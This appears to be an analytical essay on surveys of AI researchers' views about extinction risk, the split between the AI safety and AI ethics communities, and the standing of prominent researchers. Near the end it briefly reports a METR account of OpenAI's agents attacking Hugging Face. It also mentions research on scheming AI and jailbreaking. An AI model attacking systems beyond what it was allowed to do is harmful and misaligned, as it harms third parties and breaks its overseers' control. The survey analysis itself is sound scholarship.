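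Dietterich's 2015 grant came from the programme that Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for, but he still criticised a survey with some of the same backers. His case is a reason not to judge people by their donors, though it is weak evidence about less established researchers, who have more to lose.

The donors' views are a good reason to read the questionnaire closely, but not to dismiss the answers. Those views may distort the overall picture of researchers' opinions more than they distort any single result. If the same few donors pay for repeated surveys about extinction, and nobody pays for equally large surveys about discrimination or surveillance, the public will hear much more about researchers' opinions on extinction, even if every survey is conducted honestly. Donors with other priorities could correct this by paying for their own surveys, with different questions and a different list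 of conferences.

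## What surveys show AI researchers believe

In one large survey, half of AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extinction or something comparably bad. In an even larger survey, only about 3 per cent of researchers named extinction as their main worry. People who fear extinction can cite the first result, and people who consider the fear exaggerated can cite the second. Both figures are accurate, and they differ because the researchers were answering different questions.

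### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. In October 2023, they offered $50 to about 20,000 people to take part, all of whom had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 2,778 responded.

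AI Impacts asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist one day. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

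| Event | Answers | Median probability | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

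Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The third row still has a higher median, but this could be chance, because different people answered the two questions and the difference between 47 and 51 per cent is small. Most people choose round numbers, so a few extra answers of 10 per cent were enough to double the median.

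The median is a better guide than the mean to what a typical respondent thought, because the mean is more affected by a minority who give high estimates. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 95, the median is 5 and the mean is 14. The mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent, and on one of the extinction questions it was 16.2 per cent.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the well-known warnings about existential risk that followed. Respondents' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the median estimate stayed at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. The 2023 survey recruited from four more publication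 venues, but respondents from the two original conferences answered much like the others. So there is no sign that the warnings had made the typical researcher more fearful, at least by that autumn.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), used a looser question. In May and June 2022 it polled people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent of 327 respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64 per cent disagreed.

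This result is hard to convert into a probability of extinction because people could survive a nuclear war, and "plausible" might mean 1 per cent to one reader and 30 per cent to another. The statement also leaves out disasters in which a person uses AI to make a weapon, since the AI system would not have made the decision. The result does show that about a third of these specialists took the possibility of an enormous disaster seriously six months before ChatGPT.

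### What worries them most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. They ran the survey in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One of the questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended. The team sorted 3,718 answers to it into about 50 categories, putting some in two or three.

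Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and the effect on jobs with 7.1. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent, about 125 people. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

With so many categories, however, almost every worry gets a small share. Bias got 4.5 per cent and privacy 4.0. The 3.4 per cent for existential risk therefore doesn't show that researchers hardly care about extinction, any more than the figure for bias shows that they hardly care about discrimination. The existential risk figure also depends on where the team drew the lines between categories. Alignment and control got 4.0 per cent, advanced AI 2.0, unspecified fears about safety 1.6 and disempowerment 1.0. Someone who wrote about relying on AI that may not be aligned with human interests might have been thinking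 of extinction or of an unfair loan decision. Adding all four of these categories to existential risk gives at most 12 per cent, so people who put such dangers first are still a minority.

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys ask different questions, so a researcher can give extinction a substantial probability in one and not mention it in the other. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will one day cause extinction, but is certain that the fake videos she sees in every election campaign do harm. When AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction, her answer puts her in the half of respondents who gave at least 5 per cent. When UCL asks for the one thing that worries her most, she writes "misinformation", as 8.8 per cent of respondents did. If every AI researcher were like her, AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent and UCL would report that nobody named extinction.

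Her answers may be consistent, though some people would disagree because a 5 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to fake videos. She may think the catastrophe is a century away, or that she can do nothing about it. Or she may have written 5 per cent because she considers extinction unlikely but can't rule it out, without intending the number to be used in such a calculation. Neither survey shows which of these explanations is most common.

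The AI Impacts survey is direct evidence that researchers hold both views. In it, 1,345 respondents from the same sample that produced the 5 per cent median rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six per cent said the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent each for authoritarian control and dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, and 71 per cent for economic inequality. When Grace and colleagues ranked the 11 by extreme concern, bias came sixth, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

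AI researchers' opinions on policy don't follow the camps either. In 2023, 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research that reduces the risks of AI, up from 49 per cent in 2016. AI Impacts gave all respondents examples of such research, and adding work on detecting and reducing bias for half of them made no measurable difference to the answers. When asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. Many researchers who see some chance of extinction evidently don't want progress to slow down.

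### Did the questions produce the answers?

Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the survey was slanted towards fear of extinction. He objected in particular to questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist. He told Scientific American that people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey was mainly about how much to worry. He doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. He would rather see money go to careful research on each risk and benefit.

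The assumption he disliked, that machines would surpass people at everything, can't explain the headline result. Only the first question in the table above includes it, and more respondents to the other three gave a probability of 10 per cent or higher. His wider point is stronger, because all four questions mention extinction, so even people who had never thought of it had to give it a probability. In the UCL survey, few people brought it up unprompted.

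Good evidence also supports his doubt about careful analysis. On average, respondents saw an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the same chance for every *occupation* at 2116, though the two mean nearly the same thing. Small changes in the form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years put an even chance of machines surpassing people at every task 17 years away, while the answers of those given years and asked for probabilities implied 34.

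An experiment by Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, found an even larger effect. Members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI to be nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". In a different part of that project, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction.

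In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that a respondent who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent, so an answer of 5 per cent is unlikely to be rounded up from a tiny probability. She adds that people who have thought more about the subject, and so had more time to consider rare events, give somewhat higher numbers. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that respondents meant something tiny, but it doesn't show that they could tell a 5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk.

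On framing, Grace points out that half of the respondents rated ordinary dangers such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, and that several wordings led to similar results. Critics had also suspected that annoyed respondents dropped out, leaving the worried ones. But 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, and on average 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the median answer would still be 5 per cent even if the least worried 5 per cent had left early and the next 5 per cent had skipped the extinction question. Some critics may have mistaken the random assignment of questions for dropout, since only about a quarter of respondents received the question about the next 100 years.

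Most of the funders worry about extinction, but Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also went to paying respondents, which makes a survey less biased. This is a good answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but the ease of raising money could also be a sign that she and her funders share the same assumptions.

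She also concedes that three of the questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. Most headlines ignored this. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for ever might count as disempowerment. The survey can't separate extinction from disempowerment, so "researchers see a 5 per cent chance of extinction" is a stronger claim than the answers support.

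Grace defends the survey mainly by pointing out that it disproves a claim people used to make, that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. Like Etzioni's 2016 poll, the survey is evidence about opinion but a poor measure of the danger itself.

### Who answered

Most of the people these surveys were meant to represent did not take part. The table includes a smaller survey from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which went mostly to people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

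| Survey | Date | People invited or eligible | Responses analysed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | About 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

UCL's own response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, including people who gave up or whose answers the team later left out.

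A low response rate can greatly change a survey's result. In the AI Impacts survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a chance below 5 per cent, the share among everyone invited would be about 9 per cent. This is an extreme assumption, and nobody has found a reason to think the nonrespondents were so uniform. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people who dislike talk of extinction had little reason to ignore it on that account.

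AI Impacts also compared public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that women, people working in industry and senior researchers were underrepresented. Margaret Mitchell had suspected that senior researchers would be. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her, and she guessed that other busy people would do the same. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average person invited. But 59 per cent of those who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, almost the same share as among all respondents. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48 per cent, so a survey with more of them might find slightly less concern.

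AI safety researchers were probably more willing than others to take part, but they were too few to produce the result. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people. If all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, then about 53 per cent of the other respondents did too.

The UCL survey had more respondents but fewer protections against response bias. It offered no payment, and O’Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts considers its own methods better in most respects. It has an interest in saying so, since the UCL researchers say the framing of its survey undermines its findings. But the published details on response rates and checks for bias favour AI Impacts.

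Researchers also answered all four surveys before the incidents of July 2026. AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026 but conducted it in 2024. The news site Cybernews published a more recent poll in October 2026, but it is weak evidence because it included 103 researchers, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. To find out whether the attack on Hugging Face changed researchers' minds, someone would have to repeat an earlier question with a similar sample.

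### Safety leaders, academics and company researchers

Concern varies far more between specialities than the overall medians show. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median estimate was 25 per cent, five times the usual AI Impacts figure. Safety leaders may know the arguments better, or people who already consider the danger large may be more likely to make a career of preventing it. Comparing medians can't show which explanation is right, so the leaders' higher figure can't be assumed to reflect greater expertise.

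Researchers' views on AI risk differed more clearly by whether they thought AGI inevitable than by whether they worked in industry. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5 per cent among both academics and people in industry. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and 7 per cent of them named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere. Among all respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2 per cent about hype, compared with 1 and 10 per cent among those who did not.

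Few companies that employ AI researchers are trying to build superintelligence. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked more closely at those few. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at frontier AI companies and nine academics, about whether AI systems would take over AI research and set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had predicted.

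Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce a groundbreaking idea, partly because even people can't recognise one in advance.

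The interviewees explained this difference in several ways. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Others said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have to impress investors. A professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

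The two groups also differed in what they felt free to discuss. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. One of them thought that academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If so, some academics may be more worried than they sound. Similarly, some company employees who think the idea is nonsense may keep quiet.

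These interviews are more useful for understanding researchers' reasons than for estimating how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as the intelligence explosion, and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The sample was therefore unlikely to include people who had never thought much about the subject, and "20 of 25" is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

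### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt, or interest cause familiarity?

Safety researchers sometimes suspect that their critics have not read their arguments. Field's survey of 111 experts is the most direct attempt to check this. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety. Field asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

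Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58 per cent said the same of scalable oversight. Respondents who knew less were also less worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

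Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the connection was fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view. Much of the correlation may be due to the AI safety researchers. There were only about ten, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, but they knew the ideas well and were by far the most worried. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how strong it is among everyone else.

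Even a strong correlation would leave the direction open. A researcher may read about instrumental convergence and become worried, or may become worried first and then look for something to read. The AI Impacts survey has the same ambiguity. People who had thought a lot about the effects of machines more intelligent than humans gave extinction or disempowerment a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that concern may have caused the thinking. (Another table in their paper shows a much wider gap, in which 71 per cent of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10 per cent. This conflicts with the median of 5 per cent that the paper reports elsewhere for people who had thought more, so the smaller gap is the safer one to use.)

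Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading could change respondents' views. He randomly assigned them one of four texts: Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain.

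If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, one would expect reading the arguments to make some difference. The experiment can't rule out that explanation, though, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a short extract is a poor substitute for knowing a field. A better test would randomly offer researchers a course of several weeks and ask for their views again a year later.

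Some of the doubters had clearly understood the arguments and rejected them. One respondent complained that the text they had read simply extended a line on a graph, and that the same method would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. The safety researchers in the sample had gaps in their knowledge too, and knew less than the others about some standard machine learning methods.

Doubt about the risks was often partial. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. It is coherent to take the danger seriously and also think that public warnings exaggerate it, but that position does not fit easily into a debate between two camps.

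### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can also misjudge what their peers believe. Michael and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers and asked them to predict how others in the field would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers thought that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were useful and that scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data, was powerful. They underestimated how many thought that the structure of language and ideas from other disciplines were important.

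These mistakes concern methods rather than extinction, but they show that claims about what "the field" thinks can be wrong even when they come from researchers who go to the same conferences and read the same papers. One possible reason for the errors is that the most successful and best-publicised work relied on scaling, which made supporters of scaling easy to notice. The same survey found an almost even split on whether language models understand language, though Bender's critics and supporters both sometimes write as if every serious researcher agreed with them on this question.

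In 2023, 55 per cent of the AI Impacts survey respondents who received the question thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still privately give human extinction from AI a 5 per cent chance. But colleagues who hear only the complaint about public misunderstanding may conclude that the researcher sees no danger at all.

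Researchers and the public also have more in common than O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL had predicted. When the team compared its results with a 2023 survey of the British public, it found that both groups ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top harms. The groups differed widely on the benefits. Thirty-six per cent of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers.

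## How the dispute affects collaboration, careers and standing

Researchers whose opinions overlap can still belong to groups that avoid each other. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Months earlier, he had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing. According to Häggström, Aaronson said in a talk that November that he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". The hostility therefore predates the open letters of 2023, though Aaronson was new to the field and was only giving an impression.

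### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division by looking at who publishes together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms narrowed these to 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 classified as mainly about safety or ethics, which had 20,690 authors.

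Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. About 45 per cent of the papers matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent both. They then combined the scores for each author. They left out people with only one paper, because including so many of them would have made the network too sparse to analyse, and kept 4,564 people.

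They then calculated homophily, the share of links that stay within a group. Suppose a network has four links between safety researchers, four between ethics researchers, and two between the groups. Eight of the ten links stay within a group, so homophily is 80 per cent. The figure for each group is lower because a link between the groups counts only once in the network's total but is included in each group's total. Safety researchers have six links, four of them with each other, so their homophily is 67 per cent.

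In the real network, homophily was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. With two groups of equal size, random mixing would give about 50 per cent. Roytburg and Miller instead compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network, one made by shuffling the authors' labels and the other by rewiring the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either kind.

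Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent were on 88 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure for 5 per cent of papers, but the results are about authors.) People with many co-authors are on most of the short routes through any network, so these figures don't by themselves show that the connection is unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 per cent were still on 86 per cent of the chains, and when they rewired the links, the figure was 77 per cent. Most of this dependence on a few people therefore has little to do with safety and ethics.

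*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, describes a similar pattern in AI safety, where people with both academic and company credentials link universities to businesses.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs of authors that a chain of a given length, or a shorter one, connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
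|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one ethics and one safety researcher are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 per cent. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered across many small groups, and over longer chains they are no closer to one another than to safety researchers.

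### How the sorting affects the result

An author can be classed as "safety" in this study without being concerned about extinction. Nine of the safety terms concern catastrophes, misuse or arms races, but the list also includes "testing", "validation" and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. "Interpretability" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term, although both can refer to finding out how a system reached a decision. Two people doing similar work could therefore be put in different groups because they use different words for it.

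Researchers don't agree on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. By that definition, an audit of biased hiring software is safety research. They find the view appealing but say it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

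Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled in advance. The keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent respectively. The researchers added the language model to remove these errors, and it agreed with human checkers more than 90 per cent of the time. They used the model only to decide whether a paper belonged in the study, and still relied on the keywords to classify it as safety or ethics.

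How the study classified authors who used terms from both lists matters more, since they make up 51 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted these authors. Their three homophily figures are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation put everyone on one side or the other, so they probably assigned each mixed author to the side whose terms he or she used more. A link between two people who both study bias and loss of control could then count as a link within safety.

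Leaving out the mixed authors would have produced a homophily of 100 per cent, because someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. Shared papers produce some homophily even when people choose their co-authors at random. If two authors have each written two papers, one of them together, half of each author's record is the same and they will tend to get similar labels. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity, so the randomised networks are too low a baseline.

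A better test would label authors by their earlier papers and then look at their later co-authors. Some separation would probably remain, but the published figures can't show how much.

Much of the separation may come from where people publish rather than from hostility. The two conferences that specialise in ethics supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, and a student who works on jailbreaking may never go to either. Comparing two neighbouring fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and language processing, would show how much separation is normal. Roytburg and Miller give one figure for all six years, so readers can't tell whether researchers collaborated less after the arguments of 2023.

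One paper recommends conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, to lower the "high social and professional cost" of crossing between the fields. That cost may exist, but co-authorship data can't measure it.

### How AI safety judges knowledge

The conference data leave out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research first appears, and some of it is never published elsewhere. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe the people who do this research as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

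Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, discusses AI on web forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The student spends spare time reading safety papers that members have posted on the forums. The student's worry about AI, career plan and reading all come from the same community.

People who reached the same conclusion on the same forum did not reach it independently, which matters for how much weight to give the field's opinions. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study AI ethics in depth, so their paper can't show that AI safety is unusual in this respect. A student who reads "Gender Shades", attends FAccT and joins Gebru's institute would follow a similar path. When someone shared the paper's opening pages on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, commenters discussed its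 long paragraphs and formatting rather than its argument.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism in more detail. Transformer had little financial reason to attack the field, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety. The article reports that a job in alignment research is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and that researchers must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

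Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow and often bad. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. A forum can provide detailed criticism much sooner. Reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, condemned the practice.

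These are good reasons to post a result online before review, as researchers throughout machine learning do, but not to skip review altogether. In 2023 David Krueger, the AI professor who had the idea for the extinction statement, listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers had given him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. With the first reason, they come close to admitting the insularity that critics complain about.

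Insularity can also make the research worse. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, and specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to the field keep reinventing existing methods. Transformer also quotes researchers who fear that studies of "scheming" AI will repeat the mistakes of people who tried to teach apes language 50 years ago. Most of the papers on scheming came from a small, close-knit group that already expected AI to be dangerous, so its members may have read too much into what the models did. These critics take the danger seriously and want more careful experiments.

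AI safety researchers also disagree among themselves. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers for it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who dissented from the field's standard views more than the interviewer had expected. The interviewer also noted that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Outsiders therefore have trouble checking these ideas and may not notice the extent of the disagreement.

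Anyone who judges AI safety by its forums will also overlook people who publish in journals and at conferences. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) draws mainly on peer-reviewed papers. It examines which risks these papers address at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and what remedies they propose. Those questions apply to ordinary design faults as well as catastrophes. Many of the safety terms in Roytburg and Miller's list likewise describe faults in systems already in use.

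### Insults and lost jobs

Bristow and colleagues collected what the two sides say about each other. Critics have called safety researchers' fears pseudo-religious, a fixation and a "fetish". People on the other side have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. Documenting these insults is much easier than showing that any of them led someone to lose a job, a grant or a publication.

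The evidence that academics looked down on safety researchers is mostly testimony. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that "singularity" was a good term even though people mock it. These accounts are consistent with one another and with that of the doctoral student who feared being taken for a crackpot, but none of the speakers named anyone who had lost a post.

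The stigma has probably weakened, at least among students. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Money may explain part of this, since the average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The rise in applications also doesn't show how a university hiring committee would treat someone who had spent two years writing for LessWrong.

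Critics also accuse safety researchers of being mouthpieces for AI companies. There is documentation of connections between them, but not of bias. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, whose models METR evaluates, and it has also hired people from grant-makers close to effective altruism. Yet in August 2026 METR published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People with such connections can evidently criticise a company, though they may do so less often than outsiders would.

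On the ethics side, the best-documented loss is Gebru's departure from Google, although she and the company disagree about whether she resigned. Bristow and colleagues report a wider complaint that companies have punished people for speaking up about algorithmic harms and now invest heavily in AI safety concerns, or at least profess to care about them. Gebru's well-known case makes the complaint credible, but one case can't show how common such punishment is.

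Company researchers who worry about the risks of AI can face obstacles too. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything that might look bad. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. If he is right, some criticism is dropped before anyone writes a paper. But Hubinger kept working at Anthropic after saying publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Coxon left the company by choice.

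Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's paper, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists also limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 papers that matched only ethics terms, and at least 1,610 of these must have appeared outside the two specialised ethics conferences, so mainstream conferences do accept work on bias and privacy. But a study of bias need not criticise any company, and a count of accepted papers omits those that reviewers rejected or researchers never wrote.

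Some loss of standing is deserved because it follows from a failed forecast, although it may feel like a penalty for holding an unpopular opinion. Safety researchers complain that opponents dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" without considering what they could become. Someone who said that language models would never do a task they can now do should expect colleagues to trust their next forecast less. The same applies to anyone who predicted superintelligence by a date that has passed.

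None of these interviews, cases or paper counts measures a penalty. Researchers could measure one by sending hiring committees applications that are identical except that some mention work on extinction and others work on discrimination. A conference could also give reviewers the same technical paper with different introductions. A large difference in their decisions would be much better evidence of a penalty than accounts of individual careers.

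Interviews better show what researchers will say in private. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen at random from people who had submitted work to two leading conferences. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety. Eighty-three agreed to share their transcripts anonymously, so most were willing to discuss the subject if nobody could identify them.

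Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is more encouraging for safety researchers than Field's experiment, in which a short text changed little. A long conversation may work better because it can answer a person's particular doubts. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people. They may also have said the conversation mattered because they liked the interviewer.

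### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

A warning can make a researcher famous without making colleagues trust them more. Reporters want a clear claim from a well-known person, while colleagues are more likely to ask whether that person has studied the question. The surveys of AI researchers covered risks, not the people who warn of them, so they can't show whether Hinton, Bengio or LeCun gained or lost respect within the field. Invitations, honours and public quarrels give some indication of their standing.

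Hinton gained the most public attention. After he left Google, newspapers introduced him as the godfather of AI, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics gave his warnings a larger audience. The prize was for his early work on neural networks, so it doesn't show that other scientists share his fears. His failed prediction about radiologists gives colleagues a reason to doubt his forecasts. He also annoyed some ethics researchers by ranking his concerns above Gebru's.

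Bengio has gained more influence with governments. He leads the international scientific review that Britain commissioned, and in October 2024 he was chosen to chair one of the European Commission's working groups on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Governments might have wanted such an eminent computer scientist even if he had never mentioned extinction. Critics such as Raji and Kapoor helped write his report and put their names on it, which is better evidence of his standing among colleagues than press coverage is.

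LeCun took the opposite side and also kept a large audience. Opponents of strict regulation can cite him as a Turing Award winner, though people who fear a takeover can point to Meta's stake in the question when he worked there. All three men had won the award before the public argument became heated, so none of them needed the argument to make a reputation. Coxon had no such record, and much of the response to his warning was about his age and his job.

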